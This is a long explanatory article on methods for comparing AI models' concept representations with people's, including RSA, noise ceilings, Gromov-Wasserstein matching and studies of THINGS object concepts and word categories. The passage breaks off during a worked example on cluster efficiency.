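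In 1991, Goldsmith, Johnson and Acton reported that the similarity between a student's network and a reference network, such as the instructor's, correlated with course grades and exam results. The correlation is stronger for demanding work such as essays. Because students are not graded on their networks, this is good evidence that relatedness ratings reveal something about how well people understand a subject. However, more links do not mean more knowledge. In Wilson's 1994 study of chemical equilibrium, high-achieving students' networks had fewer links than those of low-achieving students.

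A single score for the whole network can hide what a student is missing. In *Specificity of Structural Assessment of Knowledge*, Trumpower, Sharara and Goldsmith (2010) had 35 undergraduates learn a programming language, then compared the students' networks with their results on two types of problem. A different set of links better predicted the results on each type. Two students with the same overall score could therefore fail at different tasks.

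In a course, students' maps are compared with the instructor's map or an average of several experts' maps, and differences usually count as errors. When an AI model's map is compared with the general public's, neither is an authoritative reference, so where they differ, either could describe the world better.

### How much people differ

Marti and colleagues designed their main experiment to find out how many versions of a common concept people have. They gave each of 1,799 participants one target animal or politician, such as "finch". The participants saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, twice each, and chose the member of each pair that was more similar to the target. For example, they might decide whether a penguin or a whale is more like a finch.

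The researchers then grouped participants who gave similar answers about each target. Their method favours fewer groups, but adds one if this predicts the answers much better. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so to allow for carelessness, the researchers assumed that members of a group would agree with one another about that often. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

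Rare versions of a concept may not turn up in a sample, so the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed:

$$\hat S = S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here *S* is the number of groups found among *n* people, $f_1$ is the number of groups with one member, and $f_2$ is the number with two. If 100 people fall into 8 groups, three with one member and one with two, the estimate is about 12. A refined version of this formula gave totals of roughly 5 to 50. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of their meaning.

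The probability that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. People typically guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with their answer, even when almost nobody did.

There is good evidence that people's concepts differ, because people answered so consistently when questions were repeated, and the adjective questions gave similar numbers of groups. The exact number of versions is less certain. If people vary gradually, a method that looks for groups will still divide them into groups, much as a larger SAE dictionary splits one feature into several. Some groups may also have interpreted the question differently rather than having different concepts. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds and like a whale because both swim, and someone who always thinks of swimming will give consistent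 answers.

Marti and colleagues also put agreement between two people at 50% on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures are hard to interpret, because if a share *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is never below one half. An average of 33% must therefore measure something stricter than simple agreement.

### Noise ceilings and average maps

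People disagree with one another and are sometimes inconsistent themselves, so even a perfect model of their concepts would not predict all their answers. The best score such a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. A model that predicts 77% of human choices might be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on the ceiling.

*Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* gives enough detail to estimate how often people's answers agree. People chose which of two pieces of wood was more like a third, and the researchers collected four answers to each of 1,218 triplets. All four agreed for 47% of the triplets, three of the four agreed for 36%, and 17% were evenly split. Two answers to the same triplet therefore agreed about 70% of the time.

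A model that always gave the majority answer would have matched 82% of the answers. This overstates the ceiling, because some of those majorities arose by chance. If all four people had answered by tossing a coin, the majority answer would still have matched 69% of their answers. The true ceiling is between 70% and 82%, so the 77% the researchers' model achieved on new data is about as good as anyone could expect.

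Many comparisons use the average of a group instead of individual choices. To find the ceiling for an average, researchers can split the participants into two halves at random, average each half, and correlate the results. If the correlation between the halves is *r*, the best possible correlation with the average of the whole group is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

If *r* is 0.8, the ceiling is 0.94. The ceiling is higher than the agreement between individuals because averaging cancels out much of the variation between people. A model can therefore match the average better than any participant does without being more human than they are.

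An average map may also fail to match any individual's concepts. Suppose that half of a group rate the distance from penguin to chicken as 1 and from penguin to whale as 7, and the other half give the reverse ratings. Both distances are 4 on the average map, so the penguin is midway between the two, although nobody placed it there. A model with the same map would score perfectly. Recruiting more people would make the average more stable but no more typical of individuals. Marti and colleagues trace this warning about the "average person" to a 1963 paper by Tucker and Messick.

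It is safer to compare the model with each person separately and check whether it matches that person as well as other people do. If the participants form clear groups, each group needs its own map.

### Six scores for one pair of maps

Suppose that people and a model have both judged how different four concepts are. The most similar pair has rank 1 and the least similar has rank 6:

| Pair | People | Model |
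|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 2 |
| dog–cat | 2 | 1 |
| cat–wolf | 3 | 3 |
| dog–car | 4 | 4 |
| cat–car | 5 | 6 |
| wolf–car | 6 | 5 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two columns. For *m* pairs without ties, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two ranks of a pair, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum \delta^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times4}{6\times35}=0.886$$

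This high score comes almost entirely from the division between animals and the car. Among the three animal pairs, the correlation is only 0.5, and the two sides disagree about which pair is closest. A model that had learned only this division would give all three animal pairs the same low value and all three car pairs the same high value, and it would score 0.88. RSA doesn't show where the agreement comes from, so researchers should repeat the calculation within each category. They should also test for chance by shuffling the concept names, because the pairs share concepts and so aren't independent.

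Odd-one-out agreement is the share of triplets for which the model and people choose the same item. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* finds the two images in each triplet whose activations are most similar and takes the remaining image as the model's choice. In the example, people and the model both choose the car in all three triplets that include it. From dog, wolf and cat, people choose the cat and the model chooses the wolf. Agreement is therefore 75%, compared with an average of about 33% for random choices. A model that knew only that a car is not an animal would average 83%, because it would get the three car triplets right and guess the fourth.

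This score ignores how close each decision was and depends heavily on the mix of triplets. Its meaning also changes if the researchers first adjusted the model's activations to fit human choices, as *Aligning machine and human visual representations* does with a learned transformation. The score then measures how much of the human structure they can recover from the activations, which may be more than the model's own similarities reflect.

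Link overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the two maps' sets of links. Pathfinder reduces both maps to the same three links, dog–wolf, dog–cat and dog–car, so the overlap is 1. If the mapmaker keeps only the strongest link in each map, the overlap is 0. The score ignores the strength of the links that remain, and it treats a link that just misses the cut-off the same as one that was never close. It also needs a baseline, because two random networks with 50 links each among 30 concepts would share about six links.

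Another approach is to divide each map into clusters and compare the clusters. Mutual information *I* measures how much knowing a concept's cluster on one map helps in guessing its cluster on the other. It tends to rise with the number of clusters even when they are random, so adjusted mutual information subtracts the amount expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12(H_1+H_2)-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

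The two *H* terms measure how finely each map is divided. A score of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With two clusters, both maps group the three animals together and leave the car by itself, so the score is 1. With three clusters, people pair the dog with the wolf but the model pairs it with the cat, and the score falls to −0.2. Without the correction for chance, it would be 0.67, which looks like fairly good agreement. Cluster agreement ignores any structure within or between clusters, and, as this example shows, it can depend heavily on the number of clusters.

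Whole-network statistics describe the shape of a graph. Common ones are the average number of steps between two concepts and the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a concept are also linked to each other. They can help show whether a model's associations are as closely connected as people's, provided that both networks have the same numbers of nodes and links. But they do not depend on which concept is which, so shuffling all the names on a map would leave them unchanged.

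### Matching maps without labels

The other scores, apart from whole-network statistics, assume that "wolf" on one map corresponds to "wolf" on the other. Gromov-Wasserstein matching removes the names and looks for the pairing of concepts that makes the two sets of distances agree best:

$$\mathrm{GWD}=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here *D* and *D′* hold the distances on the two maps, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ can be read as the probability that concept *i* on one map corresponds to concept *k* on the other. For example, if dog corresponds to dog and wolf to cat, the dog–wolf distance on the first map should equal the dog–cat distance on the second. Researchers use the names only after the matching, to count how many concepts were matched to the concept with the same name.

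In the example, all six ranks agree when dog is paired with dog, car with car, people's wolf with the model's cat, and people's cat with the model's wolf. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is therefore 0, even though the model's map swaps wolf and cat relative to people's map. Only two of the four concepts are matched correctly, compared with an average of one by chance, so a distance of 0 does not show that the maps are identical.

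Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used the method to translate words by matching the distances between them in different languages. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied it to similarity ratings of 93 colours and showed that RSA can miss large differences in how well individual colours match. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.77 with those of people who have typical colour vision, and the matching paired 91.4% of the colours correctly. LAB, a standard system of colour coordinates, had a nearly as high correlation of 0.71, but the matching paired only 4.3% of its colours correctly, compared with about 1% by chance.

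Two maps can be related even when the matching rate is low. Only 11.8% of GPT-3.5's colours were matched correctly, but many of the others were paired with a similar colour. Exact matching may be too strict when a map has many near-identical items, so researchers should also count how many items land near the right one. The method can also fail on a symmetrical map, such as a ring of evenly spaced colours, which would fit just as well after any rotation.

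The calculation is also difficult. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) notes that finding the exact distance is NP-hard, which in practice means that it takes too long for all but small maps. Programs therefore search from many starting points and may find a good pairing rather than the best one. Kawakita and colleagues ran 500 searches and kept the one with the lowest distance. Choosing the search with the most correct matches would have required the names, which the method is meant to do without.

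Matching is most useful as a second test after RSA. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) uses it this way on the THINGS objects to separate image models that share the fine structure of people's judgments from those that share only the broad categories.

### Easy features dominate the scores

In the dog and car example, one obvious distinction produced most of the RSA score. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found a similar problem in neural network activations. They trained small networks to report two facts about a row of 32 zeros and ones. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number.

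The networks learned to report both features perfectly, even for rows they had not seen. But in the last layer before the answer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%, according to a later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

An invented example shows how this affects RSA. Four inputs cover every combination of the two features, and the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one. Two inputs then have a squared distance of 1 if they differ only in the hard feature, 10 if they differ only in the easy feature, and 11 if they differ in both. The correlation between these distances and those of a network that computes only the easy feature is above 0.99. For a network that computes only the hard feature, it is −0.42. The original network would seem from RSA to ignore the hard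 feature, although it computes both equally well.

Lampinen and colleagues found equally misleading results with real networks. Two networks that had both learned hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Using the cosine instead of the distance gave similar results. Although the hard feature was faint, pushing the activations along its direction changed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the easy one.

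The imbalance has two main causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more of the variation. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features can also be computed in several ways that produce different patterns of activation, so two networks can give the same answers and still have a low RSA score.

The bias has exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn, and certain training settings reversed the usual pattern. The networks were also small and trained on artificial tasks. But a strong feature can inflate the score whatever the reason for its strength. If "living or not" accounts for most of the variation in both a model's activations and people's judgments, the two will get a high score even if they differ on everything else.

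If two people compute a hard feature in different ways, their brain activity will differ, and the usual calculation of the noise ceiling treats that difference as noise. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature. In their experiments, networks trained on several easy features couldn't do the hard tasks, yet they matched the hard-feature networks better than those networks matched one another.

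Changing the score is unlikely to solve this. Researchers can instead compare the maps within categories, where the dominant feature is constant, or test for features they know the task requires. The same bias can affect the map itself, because SAE training favors features that account for a lot of the variation and may miss faint ones that the model depends on.

### Parts that resemble the brain may not do the work

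Some researchers compare models with brain activity instead of people's judgments, and treat a good match as a sign that the model and the brain solve a problem in the same way. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested this in 17 language models by looking at attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer.

The task was to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. In an earlier experiment, people had solved versions of these puzzles made of icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and their brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). Pinier and colleagues averaged the signals from the front of the scalp across participants and calculated how much they differed between each pair of the eight patterns. They then used RSA to compare each attention head's output with these 28 differences.

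They also measured how much each head contributed to the right answer by scrambling the pattern in a prompt, inserting the head's usual output from intact prompts, and checking how much more likely the right answer became. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017.

Finally, they switched heads off in order of rank and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number of random heads:

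| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those that best represent the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most like human brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The result in the top row is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose those heads for their effect on this task. Random heads are a fairer comparison for the brain-like heads, and removing the brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models. Resemblance to the brain therefore gives some indication of which heads matter, though a weak one.

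In all 17 models, heads that attended to the odd symbol in a sequence, such as the B in AAABAAA, matched where people looked. Switching these heads off usually did less harm than switching off random heads, and hardly ever did more. In five of the eight patterns, though, the odd symbol was also the answer, so it is unclear whether people looked at it because it stood out or because they had solved the puzzle.

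The study used only eight patterns and one set of brain signals, from the front of the head. Other signals or tasks might identify attention heads that matter more to the model. An attention head can also seem unimportant because other attention heads do its job when it is switched off.

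## How models' object concepts compare with people's

People's 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about the THINGS objects are public, so researchers can give a model the same triplets and analyse its answers the same way. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5, a text-only OpenAI model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google model that also took images. The news agency Xinhua (2025) called the result a "conceptual map for LLMs" (large language models).

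### Sixty-six dimensions each

Gemini received pictures of the objects, as people had, while GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short definition. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets. Du and colleagues then used SPoSE, the statistical model that had produced the human dimensions, to find dimensions that predict each model's choices. They kept 66 dimensions per model to match the human set, since more added little.

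| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for own choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

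The first two rows are about predicting a system's own choices. GPT-3.5's dimensions reached 87% of their ceiling, so they summarise its answers well, but that figure doesn't measure its agreement with people. Du and colleagues estimated the models' ceilings by repeating 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each. GPT-3.5's ceiling is surprisingly low for a temperature of 0.01, so something else may have varied, such as the order of the objects.

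For the category test, the researchers checked whether an object's 66 numbers were closer to the average for its own category than to the averages for the other 17. Chance accuracy was about 10%. Nobody had asked the models about categories, so the result is good evidence that the models sort objects into broad kinds.

The models' dimensions match individual human dimensions less closely than the term "strongly related" suggests. Du and colleagues use the term for any correlation above 0.4, and at 0.4 two dimensions share only 16% of their variation. At a threshold of 0.2, or 4% of the variation, all three systems have 38 dimensions in common.

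The labels should also be treated with some caution, because ten of the study's authors proposed them after looking at the highest-scoring objects. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on random representations, which gave no interpretable dimensions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used three recent multimodal models to describe 1,059 dimensions from grids of images. All three described round objects in one grid, but two reported no common theme in another. The paper concludes that such descriptions are informative but can't simply replace human judgments.

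### What the models left out

People's dimensions included white, red, black, tubular and grid-like, none of which had a counterpart in either model. GPT-3.5 instead had finer categories, with separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock. Gemini had some dimensions for shape and texture, such as "grainy" and "round", but none for particular colours.

Part of this gap comes from the study's design. A definition of an umbrella doesn't mention that the one in the picture is red, so GPT-3.5 could not have used its colour. Du and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of the actual pictures would bring a language model closer to people. The design doesn't explain Gemini's lack of colour dimensions, because Gemini was given the pictures.

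A more direct test of agreement used all the triplets that can be made from 48 objects. Similarities based on the choices of Qwen2-VL, an open multimodal model, correlated at 0.70 with those based on people's choices. For the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.51. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) predicted people's THINGS choices from concept representations inside language models, with accuracy below a noise ceiling of 67.7%.

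Du and colleagues also compared the maps with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The maps' dimensions had values only for the THINGS objects, so the researchers first estimated values for the new photographs from CLIP's activations. They then used RSA to compare each map with activity in small regions throughout the brain. GPT-3.5's map did about 60% as well as people's, and Gemini's about 85%. When the researchers instead used the maps to predict activity at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's did 90% as well as the human map, and Gemini's nearly matched it.

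All three maps went through CLIP, which may explain some of their similarity. CLIP can't explain all of it, though, because Gemini's map matched brain regions specialised for scenes, bodies and faces better than CLIP's own dimensions did.

### A vision network that relies on appearance

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. It can't answer questions, so they worked out its choices from its activations. They used 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and 20 million triplets. Using a method similar to SPoSE, they found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

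Two raters classified each dimension as visual (such as "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear, without knowing which system it came from. Most human dimensions were semantic, while many more of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

VGG-16 and GPT-3.5 therefore differ from people in opposite directions. The classifier gives too much weight to appearance and the language model too little.

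Mahner and colleagues used standard methods for explaining image networks to check the labels of VGG-16's dimensions. They highlighted the parts of a picture that mattered to a dimension, generated images that maximised it, and edited colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results mostly fitted the labels. But comparing VGG-16's "animal" dimension with people's revealed a difference that its plausible label and good top examples had hidden. The human dimension was consistently high for animals, while VGG-16's was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh.

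RSA gave an overall correlation of 0.55 between the two sets of similarities. To find out which dimensions drove individual choices, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how the predicted choice changed. VGG-16 and people chose the same object for different reasons in a sizeable share of triplets, and odd-one-out agreement counts these cases as successes.

### Where image models disagree with people most

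In a random triplet, the three objects may be closely related or have almost nothing in common. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, separated these cases. They collected judgments from 473 people on photographs from ImageNet, with three types of triplet:

- Coarse triplets have images from three different categories.
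- Fine triplets have three images from the same category.
- Boundary triplets have two images from one category and one from another.

Five people judged each triplet. The human score in the table is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. A model's score is how often it agreed with the majority. The arrows show the effect of retraining on human-like judgments.

| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
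|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, an image classifier | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not retrained | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| One person | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Before retraining, all three vision networks were good at boundary triplets, which closely resemble the task of classifying images. On coarse triplets, ViT-B scored barely above chance (33%). It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of texture, colour or background. A network can therefore recognise a lizard reliably without grouping it with other animals.

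The retrained networks score higher than one person on coarse and boundary triplets because they have learned something close to the average opinion.

In the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority on coarse triplets almost exactly as often as one person did. Its clearest shortfall was on fine triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe its performance less favorably, calling the Gemini models "especially weak" on coarse triplets, which is true relative to the retrained networks.

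### Retraining with human-like judgments

People's judgments of THINGS objects are too few to retrain a large vision network directly, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used them to build a teacher model that could generate more judgments.

The researchers learned a linear transformation of the activations of a large SigLIP model that made its choices, and its uncertainty about them, more like people's. The model's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. They then used the transformed model, the teacher, to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters. From these they made 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to estimate how likely each of the three pairs was to be the most similar.

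Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher. Training minimised the difference between the teacher's three probabilities and the student's, measured by relative entropy, which d'Aquin also used to compare groups of painters. Using probabilities lets a student learn that some triplets have an obvious answer and others have answers that are almost equally likely. Training also penalised large changes to the students' original weights.

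The students might have improved just by copying a stronger network, whether or not it had learned from people. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been adjusted to human choices. They also tried applying only a linear transformation to each student, fitted to the THINGS judgments, and leaving its weights alone. On coarse triplets, the results were:

| | Original | Copying the unadjusted teacher | Linear transformation only | Full method |
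|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

Copying the unadjusted teacher produced nearly two thirds of the improvement for ViT-B. It made the match worse for DINOv2, so that model's improvement depended on the human judgments.

The linear transformation shows more about what the networks had already learned. It closed almost all of the gap between SigLIP's similarity judgments and people's, and most of the gap for DINOv2. It could only reweight and combine numbers already in the networks' activations, so the information needed for human-like judgments was present in both networks but had little influence on their similarities before the transformation. In ViT-B, much of that information was missing or in a form that a linear transformation could not extract.

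Retraining also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from below 0.2 to 0.4 or more. A follow-up tested cases where a retrained network disagreed with one that lacked the human adjustment, and every participant agreed more often with the retrained network.

The benefits extended to ordinary image tasks. Retrained networks did better in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn each class from a single labelled photograph. Their accuracy on a set of photographs that image models often misclassify rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. But SigLIP models got slightly worse on corrupted images and on drawings and sculptures. In separate similarity ratings, retraining helped with animals and cars but made little difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables, possibly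 because THINGS has fewer of them.

*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) trains models with brain signals and tests them on THINGS choices, while *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) aligns multimodal language models with the 66 human dimensions. Any network retrained in these ways is poor evidence about what models learn by themselves, since its human-like structure comes partly from the retraining.

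### What text can teach about objects

Someone who has never smelled a rose can still learn from books that roses smell sweet. It is less clear whether they have the same concept of a rose as someone who has smelled one. The idea that concepts depend on perceiving and acting is called grounding. Some language models have learned from text alone, so researchers can use them to test this idea.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with models trained on language alone or on language and images. Models could learn from language about emotion, salience and how easily a concept can be pictured, so learning these did not seem to require much sensory experience. Knowledge about the senses and movement was much poorer in models trained only on text.

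Such comparisons usually take their human data from the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two large collections of word ratings. The Lancaster norms cover how strongly people experience something through each sense and which parts of the body they use to act on it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison with both sets that found the same pattern of strong agreement on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement and weaker agreement on sensory and motor ones. It also notes that earlier researchers recovered some of the structure of colour perception from text alone, so the sensory gap is only partial.

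Training on images should help with the visual part. The difference between GPT-3.5 and Gemini in the study by Du and colleagues is weak evidence for this, because the two models came from different companies and received different inputs. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) made a more useful comparison, using natural scenes. People's visual similarity judgments matched image networks trained with a language model's embeddings better than they matched the language embeddings alone. When people judged similarity from language, both matched equally well. Images therefore seem to help specifically with visual judgments.

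Training on images without language may not be enough for a network to match people's object concepts, at least if it only learns to classify the images. In the same study, networks trained to categorise images matched people's judgments worse than the language embeddings did. The researchers suggest this is because fixed labels represent every category as equally unrelated to the others.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, also found a weak but statistically reliable match between models' concepts and people's. They trained 30 networks to decide whether a photograph belonged to a category, using a 20-number vector for each concept. Across 332 concepts, the networks' average map had a correlation of 0.29 with the human similarity dimensions from THINGS and 0.14 with a set of 65 attributes based on how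 the brain processes meaning. Single networks averaged below 0.1 on both.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* suggests that human-like concepts may need only partial access to the senses, and that more sensory input may not improve them proportionally. The first suggestion is plausible for many objects, because people write a lot about what things look like and how to use them. But the remaining gaps are in the domains where experience should matter most, so the results don't show that partial access is enough.

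### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 are several generations old, and VGG-16 is older still. Results for newer models are mixed and come mostly from smaller or different tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the human score on two of the three kinds of triplet. Du and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 2,171 triplets and found that it still differed notably from people.

*Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports that GPT-4o made the same choice as people on only 47% of triplets of material pictures, where chance would be 33%. Some of the gap arises because people also disagree with one another about materials. Six dimensions were enough to account for all of GPT-4o's choices, which were more consistent with one another than people's were.

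*The Grounding Gap* repeats, with 21 leading commercial and open models, two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts. People often list feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. Taken together, the models differed greatly and consistently from people in how they grounded these concepts. Yet SAEs trained on Gemma models revealed features related to such experiences, so a model may represent a sensation internally but not mention it when asked for properties. The experiments used abstract concepts, so they don't show whether the same gap exists for objects such as a hammer or a rose.

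### Learned structure or a product of the test?

One interpretation of these results is that models acquire human-like concepts because they train on text and pictures that people made, or because people and models learn about the same world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites Du and colleagues as evidence that different systems converge. GPT-3.5 worked from definitions and people worked from pictures, yet both had dimensions for animals, food and technology, so the format of the input can't explain the similarity.

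When a language model's object concepts resemble people's, the simpler explanation is that it copied them from people, because its training text already describes animals and food as separate kinds of thing. DINOv2 is better evidence that models can learn such concepts from the world. It was trained on photographs without captions or labels, yet a linear transformation made its coarse judgments much more human-like. However, people took and selected those photographs, and the transformation was fitted to human choices.

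The match may instead be coarse, or the task may produce much of it. A forced choice among three objects leaves little room for unusual answers, and SPoSE then describes every system with a short list of non-negative numbers. As the random representations showed, these constraints can't create an "animal" dimension on their own, but they may make two systems look more alike than they are.

The results for Qwen2-VL give some support for this. Its choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's similarity judgments, while its activations had a correlation of only 0.42. The comparison is not quite fair, because the activations came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language model that chooses an answer. For Llama 3.1, whose activations came from the language model itself, the correlations were almost the same (0.51 for choices and 0.49 for activations).

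A map of a model's concepts is better supported when a different task produces a similar map, because the result shouldn't depend much on whether the map was built from odd-one-out choices or property lists. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's conceptual structure was more consistent across tasks than language models' was. The models it tested are now old, but the test is worth repeating.

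"Coarse" describes some models better than others. GPT-3.5 sorted objects into broad categories well and needed fewer dimensions per object than people. The image classifiers had the opposite problem. They separated neighbouring categories but did badly on the broad relations between them. VGG-16's "animal" dimension also included cages, a different kind of mismatch, which an overall score would not reveal.

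The task can also exaggerate the differences, because it doesn't specify what counts as similar. Du and colleagues report that prompts drawing attention to an attribute such as "red" can bring a model's choices closer to people's. In those cases, the model could use the attribute but had given it less weight than people did.

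## How language models' words and categories compare with people's

Studies of objects mostly test whether a model separates broad kinds, such as animals and tools. Researchers who study words can make a finer comparison, because psychologists have been measuring typicality since the 1970s. Typicality is how well a word fits its category. For example, people consider an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash, and a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin.

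### Categories and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, combined three classic studies of categories into a data set of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared it with more than 40 language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They needed the models' embeddings, so they left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

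The researchers grouped each model's embeddings with k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, which they set to the number of human categories. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings, which a model looks up for each token before it processes any context, and about 0.55 for embeddings from each model's best layer. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer by its agreement with the human categories.

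Every model did better than chance, but size made little difference. BERT-large, an early Google model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older programs that store one fixed embedding per word, came close to the best scores of recent models. Simple statistics about which words appear near each other are therefore enough for a program to learn much of where people draw category boundaries. Models also learn these boundaries early in training. In OLMo-7B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

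The models matched people much less closely on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. With static embeddings, BERT's correlation was 0.38, while most models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families stayed below 0.15.

Static embeddings are poorly suited to measuring typicality, though. In a model that predicts the next word, this first list of numbers mainly identifies the token, and later layers compute much of its meaning. The researchers also tested a later layer in each model and found even lower correlations. But they chose the layer that best separated the categories. That layer may place all birds close together, which would hide the differences between them, so another layer might show higher correlations.

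The cosine is also an indirect test. A model could store the fact that penguins are unusual birds without placing "penguin" further from "bird". A more direct test would be to ask each model to rate how good an example of a bird a penguin is, as psychologists asked people. This would also work for closed models.

### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress their concepts more aggressively than people do, and lose shades of meaning as a result. They base this on a score for how efficiently a set of clusters *C* describes the items *X*:

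$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert\mathbf{e}_i-\bar{\mathbf{e}}_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, which depends only on the sizes of the clusters. The second is the average squared distance between an item's embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the centre of its cluster, $\bar{\mathbf{e}}_c$. The researchers set β to 1. A lower score means a more efficient description, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tried. The researchers suggest that people keep less efficient categories because these support flexible reasoning.

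The test favours the models from the start. K-means looks for the clusters with the smallest squared distances, which is exactly what the second term measures, and the researchers measured those distances in the model's own space. An invented example with four animals on a line shows how much this matters:

| | Robin | Penguin | Trout | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the model | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
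| Position in people's judgments | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

People put the robin with the penguin and the trout with the salmon. K-means, applied to the model's positions, leaves the robin by itself and groups the other three. The scores are:

| Grouping | Scored on the model's positions | Scored on people's positions |
|---|---|---|
| People's categories | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Model's clusters | 1.31 | 2.98 |

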